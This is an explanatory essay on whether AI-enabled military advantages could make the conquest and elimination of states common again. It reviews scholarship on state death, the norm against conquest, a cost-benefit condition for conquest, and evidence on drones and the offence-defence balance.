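# Could AI-enabled military superiority bring back conquest and the elimination of states?

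## What conquest, state death and selection among states mean

Conquest is taking some or all of another state's territory by force, with the aim of keeping it. Between 1816 and 1945 it regularly eliminated whole states. Since 1945 it has rarely done so, though armies have continued to seize land. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks armed conflict, says annexations and occupations in Ukraine, the Middle East, the South China Sea and elsewhere have put the norm against conquest under "severe strain". None of these has so far eliminated a recognised state.

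Advanced artificial intelligence could make the elimination of states common again in three ways. First, it might defeat nuclear deterrence by letting an attacker find and destroy a rival's weapons before they are used, or intercept them after launch. Second, it might let a state occupy territory with fewer people. Occupation means ruling foreign territory by military force without annexing it, or before doing so. It now requires large numbers of soldiers, as well as collaborators, the local people who inform, police or administer for the occupier. Automated surveillance and policing might do much of their work. Third, AI might give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or dominate any rival, including a nuclear one, with losses it would accept.

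The route that matters depends on the victim. A state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally has no nuclear deterrent for an attacker to defeat, and the difficulty of ruling it after conquest is part of its protection. If the victim has nuclear weapons, the attacker must defeat its deterrent before conquering it.

### What counts as the death of a state

In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) considers a state dead when it formally loses control over its foreign policy to another state, and considers the death violent when force causes it. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) uses the same criterion.

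The word "formally" matters most in Fazal's definition because it sets a clear threshold. Nearly all states defer to stronger neighbours, and a definition based on how far they deferred would not have one. Under Fazal's, a historian has to establish only whether a state still conducts its foreign relations in its own name, and the end of that can usually be dated. The words "to another state" exclude cases like the collapse of Somalia's central government in 1991, when no other state took over. Lemke's *How States Die* (2025), however, counts that collapse as a death.

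Partial conquest takes part of a state's territory but leaves the state in existence. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is an example. It was also a fait accompli, a quick seizure, usually of something small, by a state betting that the victim will not fight to recover it. In an interview that summer, Tanisha Fazal spoke of Russia "nibbling at parts of Ukraine" and guessed that the West would have responded much more strongly to an attempt to take the whole country (E-International Relations, *Tanisha Fazal*, 2014).

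Annexation is a legal act in which a state declares territory it has taken to be part of itself. An occupier may annex territory, but it may also install a government or leave. Regime change replaces the people who govern and can leave the state itself intact. If the new rulers answer to a foreign government, they run a client state, which keeps its flag and borders while another state controls its main decisions. Fazal distinguished this kind of control from conquest when she wrote in the spring of 2022 that a Russian puppet government in Kyiv would have been a grave blow to Ukrainians but would not have challenged the norm against territorial conquest as such.

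### Five cases

Poland is a clear case of conquest, annexation and state death together. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it up in stages between 1772 and 1795, and no Polish state existed for over a century after the last partition. The definition fits as long as "another state" can mean three states.

The best-known date for Korea's death as a state is 1910, when Japan annexed it. But Japan had already taken control of Korea's foreign relations through a protectorate treaty in 1905, so on a strict reading Korea died then, even though it kept its emperor, government and border until the annexation. Korean ministers accepted the treaty with Japanese troops in the capital, so Korea's death counts as violent.

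In 1956 the Soviet army crushed a revolution in Hungary and installed a friendlier government. According to Fazal, Moscow wanted to keep Hungary in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and did not claim Hungarian land. Hungary became a more obedient client of Moscow, but it survived as a state and kept its embassies and its seat at the United Nations.

North Vietnam's army took Saigon in April 1975, and the two halves of the country formally merged the following year. Fazal lists this among the few conquests since 1945. On balance it counts as one, even though both governments had at times maintained that Vietnam was a single country, which would make the war a civil war. South Vietnam had its own diplomatic relations with many states, and it lost them because the North invaded.

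A state can die violently without conquest, as Iraq did in 2003. The United States toppled the government and ran the country through an occupation authority until June 2004, when a formally sovereign government returned. Fazal counts this occupation as a violent state death, while noting that Washington did not seek Iraqi territory. Iraq's borders did not change. Ukraine, by contrast, suffered conquest in 2014 but survived as a state.

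Iraq counts as a state death but Hungary does not, although Hungary took direction from Moscow for three decades after 1956. The criterion gives clear dates but misses control that leaves a state's outward forms intact. This omission may come to matter more. A conqueror able to run a client government with little effort would have little reason to abolish the state, so the number of formal deaths could stay flat while real independence disappeared. Lemke widens the definition of a state to any political body that controls a populated territory, recognised or not. This adds many more deaths, including cases where an unrecognised contender replaces a government. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing the book, allows that this may be reasonable but asks whether regime change by a group that held no territory would then have to count too. The narrower definition at least separates state death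 from regime change in most cases, provided that client states are tracked separately.

### How often states died

According to Fazal (2022), a state disappeared from the map about once every three years from 1816 to 1945, or roughly 43 in all. She estimates that there were about a third as many states then as now, so the same risk per state would today eliminate about one a year. About a quarter of all states in the period died violently.

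About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance to the takeover was an important predictor of return. Korea returned after 1945 as two states. Poland, which died too early to be included in these figures, did not return until 1918.

Fazal's earlier work also finds a break in 1945 but gives different figures for the period before it. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) analysed the timing of state deaths statistically and found that violent death, meaning conquest and occupation, "virtually ceases after 1945". The totals behind that result come from a second-hand source, Knowt's unsigned study notes on the article, which list 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. If the notes are accurate, the 2004 figure of a "quarter" covered deaths of every kind, and about 17 per cent of states died violently.

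The most often quoted figure is higher still. Fazal writes in *State Death* (2007) that about half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist. This is consistent with the figure of a quarter, because it covers only states that existed in 1816, not the many formed since, and includes peaceful exits, such as voluntary mergers, as well as violent ones.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about which polities were states. The standard register, from the Correlates of War research project, lists only 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* attributes this to a rule that a state must have hosted both British and French diplomats of at least the rank of chargé d'affaires. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, add that the register leaves out many mid-sized states before 1920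 because it applies its size requirement inconsistently.

Fazal loosened the diplomatic rule for her book. She explains in *State Membership in the International System* that she searched the British and French archives for treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation, and admitted any sufficiently populous polity that had signed one. This probably accounts for much of the gap between 17 per cent and a quarter, since a treaty rule admits many polities that colonial powers later absorbed.

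Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, drop the European test. They require a state to have a population of at least 10,000, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. By these criteria, they count 482 states between 1816 and 2016, including about 219 in 1820. Butcher (2025), in *Before Colonization*, reports that there were more states in 1825 than there are today. This is hard to reconcile with Fazal's figure of "a third as many".

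The effect on the death rate is large. The second version of the dataset added 120 entries to the first, among them Benin, Hunza and a string of small German principalities. All but two of the 120 had ended by 1911, and the last ended in 1944. These losses alone amount to nearly one a year, about three times Fazal's rate for all states. Not all of them were violent, and the codebook has separate categories for colonisation, conquest or annexation, unification, dissolution and partition. But the older list fairly clearly undercounts state deaths, because including only states with diplomatic missions leaves out the states most likely to die. Fazal observes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened missions there, and that invasion often followed.

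The longer list makes state deaths harder to date. Butcher describes most of the non-Western states as decentralised, with fuzzy borders, overlapping sovereignty and vassals who had wide autonomy. When two overlords both have a say in a vassal's dealings with outsiders, its "formal loss of control over foreign policy" may have no date. The rate of state death before 1945 is therefore uncertain by a factor of several. The drop after 1945 looks much more certain, because none of the 120 added states died after that year. A drop in state deaths is a narrower change than a decline in war. *Is War in Decline* (2025), a survey of the evidence, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily done so.

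### Selection among states

If states began to die often again, the survivors might come to differ in kind from the states of today. Selection among states is a change in which kinds of state exist because some kinds are eliminated more often than others. It requires that states differ in some trait, that the trait affects their chance of survival, and that survivors keep the trait or pass it on to states they found or states that copy them. A high death rate alone is not enough. Fazal found in 2004 that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, while the link between power and survival was "tenuous". A state is a buffer because of where it lies, and after two rivals divide it between them, another small state may become a buffer. Elimination of this sort can therefore go on for a century without making the surviving states any more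 warlike, more centralised or better governed. Whether any trait meets all three conditions is a difficult empirical question.

### Deterrence and AI-enabled superiority

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which works only if the weapons would survive a surprise attack. A state has a second-strike capability when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating nuclear strike. States pursue this by hiding warheads in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. They want to guard against a disarming first strike, which is meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used. That is a demanding standard, since an attacker that destroys 95 out of 100 warheads may still lose five cities. Some nuclear states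 also practise extended deterrence, which means promising to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Many states without nuclear weapons rely on such promises.

AI-enabled superiority can mean several kinds of lead, which help against different obstacles to conquest. Better weapons, such as drones that find and follow a target with no pilot, help mainly in taking ground. Better intelligence may matter more against a nuclear power, because software that sorts satellite images, radio intercepts and sonar fast enough might locate the launchers and submarines a second strike depends on. AI could also reduce the burden of using force. Soldiers need pay, training and rest, and their deaths can weaken political support at home, so an occupier would face fewer of these problems if machines stood guard or watched streets. Faster research and production would take the longest to show on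 a battlefield but may be the largest lead, since a state that designs and builds everything sooner can pull ahead in all three other areas. People usually imagine a decisive advantage arising this way.

Military superiority is relative to what the other side has. Where both armies field the same drones, the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to take ground compared with holding it, given the technology and forces of both sides. Superiority in battle also does not guarantee control afterwards. American forces brought down the Iraqi government in about three weeks in 2003, then struggled for years to control the country, even though they had the same superiority.

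## Why violent state death became rare after 1945

Violent state death became rare after 1945. Around that year, governments signed a charter forbidding the use of force against other states' territory, the United States became the world's strongest power and built the first nuclear weapons, and the colonial empires began to break up. Scholars disagree about which of these changes protected states, and they cannot resolve the disagreement from the dates alone because the changes happened at nearly the same time.

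The size of the change is easier to establish. The Economist estimated in October 2022 that in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940 perhaps 1 per cent of the world's population came under new rulers through conquest. In the forty years before 2022, excluding Ukraine, the figure was below 100,000 people, or about 0.001 per cent. Almost all of them lived in areas that changed hands in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

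### The rival explanations

The best-known explanation is a norm against conquest, meaning a shared expectation that states ought not to conquer one another. States enforce it through criticism, sanctions or a refusal to recognise what a conqueror has taken. Mark Zacher argues in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that liberal democracies turned against conquest because they saw it as a cause of major wars and a violation of self-determination. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), date the turning point to 1928, when the Kellogg–Briand Pact outlawed war. They argue that conquerors could no longer gain lawful title to the land they took, as they had before the pact.

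Kerry Goettlich notes in Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* that virtually every government endorses the norm of territorial integrity and hardly anyone openly defends annexation by force. But he doubts that the norm was new. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) argues that European international law already set meaningful limits on conquest in the nineteenth century, including a principle of "territorial inviolability". States still died regularly in that century, so a legal rule cannot have been enough to protect them. A defender of the norm could answer that the older law left most of Asia and Africa unprotected, and that the change after 1945 was to extend it to everyone.

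A norm may also need an enforcer, and Fazal argues that the United States imposed this one on the rest of the world. She traces the policy to Woodrow Wilson, who she says could defend territorial integrity more easily because his country had already completed its own conquests. If she is right, the protection depends on Washington, and she warned in 2007 that a shift in American power could bring violent state death back. However, the United States has enforced the norm unevenly. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, points out that it tolerated seizures by its partners Israel in 1967 and Turkey in 1974. Methfessel (2025), in *Territorial conflicts on the world stage*, finds that the UN Security Council mostly failed to enforce the norm, yet borders stayed surprisingly stable throughout the Cold War.

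Other scholars think states avoid conquest because they fear war. *War is on the Rocks* (Mueller 2021) counted only four wars between states in the previous thirty years and found that developed countries had avoided major conflict with one another for 75 years. Mueller has long argued that this did not require nuclear weapons, because two world wars had already discredited war among the countries that fought them. Most accounts give nuclear weapons a larger role. A nuclear-armed victim can do more damage to an attacker than any territory is worth, even while losing the war. But nuclear weapons directly protect only the states that have them and, less certainly, their allies, so they do not explain why Bolivia or Zambia has survived.

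The economic explanation is that land became less worth taking. Farms and mines once produced most of a state's wealth. Industry and services rely more on skilled people, who may flee an invader or work badly under one. Open trade also lets a state buy what it would once have had to seize. Schultz cites research by Jonathan Markowitz and colleagues, who found that richer states and those less dependent on natural resources make fewer territorial claims. The argument is weaker for oilfields and strategic straits, and scholars dispute whether conquering industrial societies ever stopped being profitable.

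Finally, people resist foreign rule. The Economist adds that citizens now expect schools, health care and jobs from a state, so an occupier has more to pay for and more to fight over with the people it rules. They often clash over primary schools, where children learn a language and a national identity. But resistance to foreign rule does not easily explain why conquest declined when it did. Koreans were at least as attached to their country in 1910 as other peoples were in 1950, and Japan still annexed it. Nationalism explains well why many of the states that died violently later returned. It explains the drop in new conquests only if would-be conquerors learned from the experience of earlier ones.

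### Small seizures and whole states

If the norm against conquest explained why violent state death became rare, territorial seizures of every size should have become rarer. Altman (2020) tested this in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, using a new and fuller list of conquest attempts. Earlier studies had concluded that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and almost ceased after 1975. Altman found that this was true of attempts to take whole states, but that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than those studies had recognised.

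The method of conquest also changed. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often attempted a fait accompli. They have increasingly chosen sparsely populated places with no garrison, where the victim is less likely to fight, and seizures of such places have not declined. Altman therefore concludes that the constraint is on "war-prone aggression, not territorial revision", and that conquest changed because war declined, rather than the other way round.

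The Economist used Altman's data to make a seemingly opposite point. Excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year around the First World War to almost none. Both readings can be true, and the norm can still be defended. Many recent seizures have been in places where sovereignty was already unclear, and a government that takes only disputed territory may be avoiding condemnation as well as war.

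Attackers' preference for undefended places helps to separate these motives. Taking an island is equally unlawful whether or not soldiers are stationed on it, but killing the soldiers makes war much more likely. An attacker worried only about the law would have no reason to avoid garrisons. The preference therefore favours Altman's explanation, though it does not exclude some influence from the norm. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises his later book, *Taking Territory*, which extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and again finds that small seizures persisted while large ones became rarer. The book also finds that many wars since 1945 began with a fait accompli that went wrong, so an attacker who counts on avoiding war takes a real risk.

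### Whether the drop happened everywhere

Douglas Lemke tests the norm in another way in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of *How States Die*. Using data on the developing world, he asks whether state death became less likely after 1945, and whether the norm might have helped states survive indirectly, through trade, international organisations or superpower support. He finds that death became less likely for the unrecognised states he calls territorial contenders, but finds no such improvement for recognised states. The established result therefore does not reappear when the developed world is left out.

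This is hard to explain by the norm, which is supposed to govern relations between recognised states and so should protect them first. Several rival explanations better fit a drop that depends on the developed world. Europe and Japan had the ruined cities, the American alliances and the economies that were hardest to loot, and Europe had most of the nuclear weapons.

Lemke's result may partly reflect who counted as a state. Few non-Western polities had diplomatic recognition before 1945, so the developing world had few recognised states whose deaths could later become rarer. If colonial powers absorbed many of his contenders, the contenders' improved survival may simply be due to the end of colonial conquest. The norm and the exhaustion of the empires could each have contributed to that.

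Schultz's regional evidence also counts against any single-cause explanation. Latin American states had settled most of their territorial disputes by the 1930s, and none of the settled borders was disputed again during the Second World War, when order collapsed elsewhere. African governments agreed soon after independence to keep the colonial borders because almost all of them had something to lose from redrawing the map. This arrangement did not depend on nuclear weapons, and according to the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst, whom Schultz cites, Africa did not need the United States to create or maintain it.

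### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq's attempt to annex Kuwait is the clearest case since 1945 of other states reversing an attack on a whole state. Iraqi troops invaded on 2 August 1990, and later that month Saddam Hussein declared Kuwait Iraq's nineteenth governorate. The Security Council condemned the invasion almost at once and passed eleven more resolutions. Kuwait's government went into exile but kept its seat at the United Nations. When Saddam ignored the deadlines for withdrawal, an American-led coalition of 35 countries defeated his army in six weeks.

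Several of the supposed protections were missing or failed in Kuwait. It had no nuclear weapons and no defence treaty with a nuclear power. Its wealth was oil, which an invader could seize along with the land, so the declining value of territory offered it little safety. Kuwaitis resisted the occupation but could not end it. The border was settled in law, since Iraq had recognised Kuwait's independence in 1963, but Iraq invaded anyway. According to The Economist, Saddam wrongly believed that other states would let him keep the country.

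Supporters of the norm against conquest can point to how quickly other states condemned Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait and how broad the coalition against it was. But the same norm was in force when Turkey occupied northern Cyprus in 1974 and when Moroccan and Mauritanian troops entered Western Sahara in 1975, and no coalition came to expel them. The 1990 case differed because the United States had both a strong interest in Gulf oil and, with the Cold War ending, no superpower opposing it. The norm probably made the coalition easier to assemble, as Schultz suggests, but judging by these cases, it would not have freed Kuwait without American forces.

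### How many borders are open to dispute

If fear of punishment were all that held states back, weaker enforcement should release a large number of suppressed claims. Schultz thinks this unlikely because most governments have no claim to press. He estimates the state of every land border in 2025 by looking at pairs of neighbouring states:

| Condition of the border in 2025 | Share of neighbouring pairs |
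|---|---|
| Never disputed, or last dispute resolved at least 20 years ago | 80% |
| Last dispute resolved within the past 20 years | 6% |
| Unresolved claim, no military confrontation for at least 20 years | 7% |
| Active dispute with a military confrontation in the past 20 years | 7% (24 pairs) |

New disputes become very rare once a pair of states has gone two decades without one. Schultz attributes this to habit and convenience. When a border is fixed, people know whose police to call and where to pay taxes, and investors have more confidence. The trade that follows gives both governments something to lose.

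These figures are reassuring about the next few years, but they measure how much territory states seek under today's deterrents. A state can also want territory for a long time without acting. Schultz's example is Russia, which longed for Crimea but did not seize it until an opportunity arose. Forced border changes before 1945 came in clusters, especially around the world wars, when smaller states such as Hungary and Italy joined a stronger aggressor for a share of the gains. A low rate of new disputes in quiet decades is therefore weak evidence of what would follow a successful conquest by a great power. The table also covers only neighbours, whereas Britain took much of its empire from states thousands of miles away.

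### What each explanation implies about AI

If technology and economics reduced states' appetite for territory, Schultz expects the reduction to last unless the sources of growth and military power change dramatically. He does not discuss AI, but advanced AI could be such a change. Which states it would endanger depends on what has been protecting them.

If nuclear weapons have been the main protection against conquest, using AI to get around them would matter most to nuclear states and their allies. If the lives and money lost in war have been a more important deterrent, autonomous weapons might encourage attacks by sparing the attacker's soldiers, but they would discourage attacks if they helped the defender more. If resistance to occupation has been the main obstacle, automated surveillance and policing would matter most.

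AI could make territory either more or less valuable to a conqueror. If machines did most of the work, a conqueror would have less reason to worry about skilled people fleeing, and it might want land, minerals and power stations more than before. But if the most valuable assets were software and expertise, it could perhaps steal or buy them without taking any land.

AI has no obvious direct effect on the norm against conquest, but it could determine who can enforce it. A conqueror with a decisive advantage could ignore sanctions and defeat a coalition. If the United States held that advantage, the safety of other states would depend heavily on American intentions.

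### The conquest condition

A single inequality can hold all these considerations. Conquest pays when

**p(G − H) > W + qD + T**

The attacker wins with probability *p*. If it wins, it gains territory worth *G* but bears the burden *H* of holding it. The war causes it losses *W* whether it wins or loses. With probability *q* it suffers devastating retaliation, which does damage *D*. Penalties from third parties, such as sanctions, do it harm *T*. In the economic explanation, *G* has fallen, and in the explanation from nationalism, *H* is high. Fear of war works through *W*, nuclear deterrence through *qD*, and the norm and American power mainly through *T*.

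Suppose a territory is worth 100 and costs 120 to hold. Winning it then produces a loss of 20, so conquest is not worthwhile at any probability of victory, *p*. Neither an unbeatable army nor a perfect defence against nuclear missiles would change that.

Now suppose automated policing cuts the cost of holding the territory to 30, the chance of winning is 0.6, the war costs 30 and the penalties are 5. The expected gain is 0.6 × (100 − 30) = 42, which leaves a surplus of 7 after subtracting 35 for the war and penalties. The attacker therefore gains from conquest if the victim cannot retaliate devastatingly. If the victim has nuclear weapons and could do damage of 1,000, the expected damage, 1,000*q*, must be less than 7, so the attacker gains only if the chance of retaliation, *q*, is below 0.7 per cent.

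Better conventional weapons would not relax that limit much. Even if victory were certain, the surplus would rise only to 35, and the attacker could accept at most a 3.5 per cent chance of retaliation. Third parties could remove the original surplus of 7 by raising their penalties from 5 to 12. On these numbers, easier occupation would endanger non-nuclear states long before nuclear ones, but modest outside help could still save the non-nuclear states.

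The inequality treats its terms as independent, but they affect one another. A government facing the loss of its whole country is more likely to use nuclear weapons than one losing an island, so *q* may rise as the attacker takes more territory. A quick victory may reduce both the cost of the war and the penalties, because other states have less time to act. The 1991 coalition penalised Iraq and also took back Kuwait, so Iraq lost the gain as well.

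It also compares conquest with the status quo, when the right comparison for a buffer state is with losing it to a rival. Fazal argues that each of two rivals fears the other will take the state between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Suppose conquering the buffer would leave one rival 10 units worse off overall, but losing it to the other would leave it 25 units worse off. If it is sure the other is about to move, it will conquer the buffer to avoid the larger loss. Schultz gives the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states in 1940 as an example of conquest to limit a rival's gains.

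The people who decide on conquest may also escape the harm it does to their state. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) finds that the material or ethnic value of land largely fails to explain the seizures since 1945. It argues that people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, often because this can advance a military officer's career. An officer may be promoted for an operation that leaves the state worse off. These incentives matter more for small seizures than for the conquest of whole states, where the harm to the attacker is too large for its government to overlook, though the government may still misjudge it, as Saddam did.

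The gains can also accumulate. Schultz cites a study of Europe between 1490 and 1790 by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, in which states that grew through war tended to grow further. A conquest that fails the condition on its own might therefore still be worthwhile as the first of several. Even when the condition is met, conquest may not happen, because the attacker can get most of what it wants from trade or a client state, or because the victim sees that it would lose and gives in without a fight.

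## Whether drones and autonomous weapons favour the attacker

Drones and autonomous weapons affect two terms in the conquest condition: *p*, the attacker's chance of winning, and *W*, what it loses by fighting. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, vehicle or boat that a person usually steers by radio. An autonomous weapon uses software to find or follow its target without human guidance for at least part of the attack.

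### Measuring the offence-defence balance

Offence-defence theory holds that states are less secure when the offence-defence balance favours attackers. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera suggests another measure, the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, which is close to *p*. He adds that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so an "offence-dominant" period is one in which conquest is easier than usual.

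Critics of offence-defence theory say it has no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether a meaningful balance exists at all. The standard objection is that the same weapons produce very different results when different armies use them. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) builds a theory on this point. *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, contrasts his emphasis on "force employment", meaning how an army uses what it has, with the Pentagon's emphasis on technology.

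Biddle's "modern system" is a set of methods that armies developed during the First World War to survive machine guns and massed artillery. Soldiers take cover, spread out in small groups and move while others fire to keep the enemy down. Infantry, armour and artillery work together, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. An army that fights this way offers few targets, so better enemy weapons do it only limited harm, while armies that fight in the open suffer more with each improvement.

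### Technology and skill in the 1991 Gulf War

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait lost about 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Even the best forecast published before the war overestimated casualties threefold. At the Battle of 73 Easting, nine American tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

The Dupuy Institute describes a dispute over why the 1991 Gulf War was so one-sided. One camp credits stealth aircraft, guided missiles and command of the air, and the other credits better training and more dedicated soldiers. Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that neither explanation is enough. US Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights fought Iraqi armoured divisions, yet lost fewer tanks than the better-equipped US Army. At the Army's desert training centre, units with the newest tanks almost always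 lost mock battles to a practised opponent whose vehicles simulated older Soviet tanks. But skill alone does not explain the result either, because Israel in 1967 and Britain against Italy in 1941 arguably had comparable advantages in skill, and both lost soldiers at no less than ten times the coalition's rate.

Biddle argues that technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. Iraq's Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds were visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop modern tank rounds. Such errors would have been harmful but not necessarily catastrophic against attackers on foot with short-range machine guns. They were fatal against attackers with thermal sights and guns effective at 3,000 metres. Weeks of bombing had also taught Iraqi crews to shelter away from their vehicles, and their forward posts gave no warning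 of the ground attack, so many tanks were probably empty when it came.

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because the Marines benefited from the same air campaign as everyone else and the opposing force at the training centre knows the ground. Still, an interaction between skill and technology explains why each looks too weak on its own. It also means a technological lead raises *p* much more against a careless defender than a competent one. The poor forecasts before the war suggest that an attacker may not know which it will face.

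### Drones in Nagorno-Karabakh

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside its internationally recognised borders that Armenians had run as a self-declared republic since a war in the early 1990s. In 44 days Azerbaijan recovered much of the region and the land around it. Early in the fighting its drones destroyed around 60 air defence systems, and many commentators concluded that drones had transformed war.

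Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested that conclusion against this war and those in Libya and Syria. They did not find that drones gave the attacker an advantage, helped the weaker side or ended close combat. Air defences and jamming had brought down many drones in Libya and Syria, including some of the models that Azerbaijan used. In Syria, Turkey tracked soldiers through their mobile phones, but lost much of its advantage when the soldiers switched to paper messages.

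Azerbaijan succeeded because it used its drones with other forces against a badly prepared opponent. It turned old An-2 aircraft into remotely piloted decoys. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the decoys, they revealed their positions. Azerbaijan then hit those positions with missiles and with drones that circle before diving onto a target. Most of Armenia's air defences dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small aircraft. Armenian troops also moved in large groups, in daylight and without air defence. Newer Russian jammers and missiles reduced the drones' advantage, but they were too few and arrived too late.

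The drones also helped the richer side. Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia in 2020 and had extensive help from Turkey. Azerbaijan still needed soldiers to take the ground. About 400 special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city of Shusha, where they fought at close range in fog that prevented drone support. Armenia surrendered after the city fell.

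Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023. After a blockade of about nine months, it attacked what remained of the republic, whose leaders gave in within about a day. More than 100,000 Armenians fled, nearly the whole population, and the republic formally ceased to exist at the start of 2024. Its army, which drones had helped to break in 2020, was too weak to resist. But the territory was also cut off, Armenia did not come to its defence, and the Russian peacekeepers stationed there did not stop the attack.

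This was not a state death by Fazal's criterion, because no member of the United Nations had recognised the republic, though Lemke's wider definition would count it. Other governments already regarded the land as Azerbaijan's, so taking it was not conquest in the strict sense and was unlikely to bring heavy penalties from third parties. An attack on a recognised state would probably have met a stronger response, so the case is better evidence about *p* and *W* than about the whole conquest condition.

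### What happens when both sides have more

Calcara and colleagues limited their conclusion to the drones of the time and focused on large ones, weighing over 600 kilograms. Small drones have since become far more numerous. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025 they made 4.5 million first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes an age of "precise mass", in which AI, new manufacturing methods and the spread of precision guidance let states field large numbers of accurate weapons cheaply.

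Increasing the size of both forces can change the balance between attacker and defender, even if they grow equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) shows this with a simple model of an invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly along the front. The attacker concentrates its soldiers in a few places, with as many in each as will fit. Defenders have an advantage wherever they fight, because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover.

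Suppose the front has ten points, at most 1,000 soldiers from each side can fight at any one of them, and an attack loses two soldiers for every defender at that point. The model then gives these results for equal forces:

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
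| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

At first, larger armies mean larger breakthroughs. With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker sends all of them against the 100 defenders at one point, loses 200 and gets 800 through. But by the time the defender has 5,000 soldiers, it has 500 at every point, enough to destroy the largest force that can attack there, so even an attacker with unlimited reserves gets nobody through in that attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under more realistic assumptions, such as allowing reinforcements. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because it could then have extended its fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

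The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything. Missile defence probably can't, because interceptors sometimes miss and cannot block every path to a target. If each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time and the defender fires one at each missile, then on average two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and 200 get through in an attack of 1,000.

Drone swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their movements, fall between ground forces and missiles. Defending drones could hover around a target and each attack several intruders in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that a defender could saturate the air. Recent evidence from Ukraine loosely fits this distinction between drones and missiles. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that cheap interceptor drones have weakened Russian attacks by slow-moving drones, while CSIS's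 *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) finds that the interception of ballistic missiles has been getting worse. A shortage of suitable interceptors could also explain the worsening interception of missiles.

### What autonomy adds

Attackers could use AI to move faster than a defender can react. With software that picks out targets from drone video and passes them to gunners within minutes, they could destroy the defender's reserves before those reach the point of attack. A swarm of drones could exhaust the defences there, and factories could replace lost drones faster than an army can train soldiers. Uncrewed weapons also reduce the attacker's casualties. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) notes that many scholars and policymakers fear this will lead states to use force more often. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, wars become likely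 when attackers have a large advantage, but they tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper, which would also lower *W*.

Drones may favour the defender because an attacker has to move. Drones that watch the front constantly make it hard to gather a large force unseen, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the attacker's early success depends on that kind of surprise. A massed force also becomes an attractive target, because a drone costing a few hundred dollars can disable a tank costing millions. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who argues that drones cannot take or hold ground. If he is right, this limits the attacker more, because a defender can succeed by making the ground impossible to cross.

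Ground robots might weaken that argument. Defense One (2026) cites a Ukrainian security official as saying that Ukraine is now "massively" adopting assaults that combine flying and ground robots. It also reports a manufacturer's claim that TFL-1, a module that adds autonomy to a drone, makes it four times more likely to hit its target. An independent test might find a smaller improvement, but a drone that can complete its attack without a radio link is much harder to jam. Jamming was one of the main defences behind the sceptical conclusion of 2022, so newer technology has probably made that conclusion outdated on this point.

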